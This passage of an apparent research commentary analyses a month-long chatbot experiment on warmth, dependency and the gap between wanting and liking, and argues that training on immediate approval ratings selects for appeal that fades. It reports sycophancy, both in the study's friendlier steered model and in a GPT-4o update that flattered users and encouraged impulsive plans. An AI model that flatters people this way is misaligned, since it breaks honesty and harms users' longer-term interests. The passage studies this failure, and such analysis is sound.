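The researchers describe the 23.0 per cent who wanted the chatbot more but liked it less as showing signs of dependency, but the table as a whole suggests that liking and wanting usually moved together. Wanting rose in about 68 per cent of people and liking fell in about 41 per cent. If these changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent of people (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both, which is more than the 23.0 per cent who did. The classification also ignores the size of a change, so someone whose liking fell by half a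 point counts the same as someone who came to hate the chatbot. And since average distress rose with every version, mainly in the last week, some people whose liking fell slightly could have ended up in this group whichever chatbot they had.

Because the last week affected every version, comparing the warm and cold versions is a better test. The warm versions put about one extra person in every 23 into the group. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that the share was roughly 21 per cent with a cold chatbot and 25 per cent with a warm one. Discussing feelings with a warm chatbot, compared with debating policy with a cold one, put one extra person in every 11 into the group. These are real differences between randomly assigned participants, and the second is large enough to matter if millions of people use such chatbots. But about a fifth of the people who talked to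 a deliberately unfriendly chatbot were also in the group.

Topic may provide a more interesting sign of a gap between wanting and liking than warmth does. Averaged over the month, people found emotional conversations no more engaging than political ones and 4 points less helpful. But those who had emotional conversations relied on the chatbot more, by almost 9 points, and were keener on AI companions in future. One of the reliance questions, though, asked whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions. People who had been discussing their personal lives would have more problems to bring than people who had been discussing politics, so their higher score may partly reflect the topic rather than greater reliance.

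A stronger experiment would keep the chatbot available after the payments stopped and record who came back. The researchers could ask everyone how much they expected to enjoy another conversation, then send some of them a notification at random times. If the notification brought people back without changing their expected or actual enjoyment, it would have triggered something much closer to "wanting".

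### What immediate approval selects for

The experiment shows that first impressions exaggerate the appeal of a warm chatbot, even if it doesn't establish a separation between wanting and liking. This matters because developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements of single conversations, which don't measure whether people will still approve a month later. People compare or rate replies, and developers train a program to predict which replies people will approve of, then train the chatbot to give more of them.

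In Kirk's experiment, a developer using only first-day ratings would still have picked the right chatbot, since the warm versions were still slightly more engaging on the last day. Those ratings could mislead a developer if warmth made a chatbot worse in some other way. For example, if a warmer chatbot were also less accurate, and users minded this as much as a loss of 6 points (an invented number), the warmer version would win by 11 − 6 = 5 points in first conversations but lose by 6 − 4 = 2 points in twentieth conversations. A developer who saw only the first ratings would choose the warmer, less accurate version, even though most of its added appeal wears off.

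The downside may well be real. Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector to make the model friendlier, but it also made the model more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, which it described the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update had done well in standard tests and in a small trial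 with users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

The users who pressed thumbs-up may have enjoyed the flattery, so their ratings could have accurately recorded liking in the moment. If so, the episode involved no split between wanting and liking, and the ratings failed only to measure what the conversation was worth to users later, after they had sent an angry letter or quit their jobs. Even a perfect measurement of pleasure from people's faces would have had the same flaw.

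Developers could instead train on a later outcome. Milli and colleagues mention a method that uses people's return visits to judge whether a platform's recommendations served their considered preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend the same approach based on their model. Return visits are easy to count, but they can mislead, because a student caught in a collective trap also returns every day. Asking people how they are after a month is more direct, but slow and imprecise. With about 2,000 people and four weeks of daily conversations, Kirk and colleagues could measure the effect of warmth on emotional health only to within 0.05 standard deviations either way. To compare dozens of small changes to a chatbot, a developer would need far more people or time, whereas thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds of each reply.
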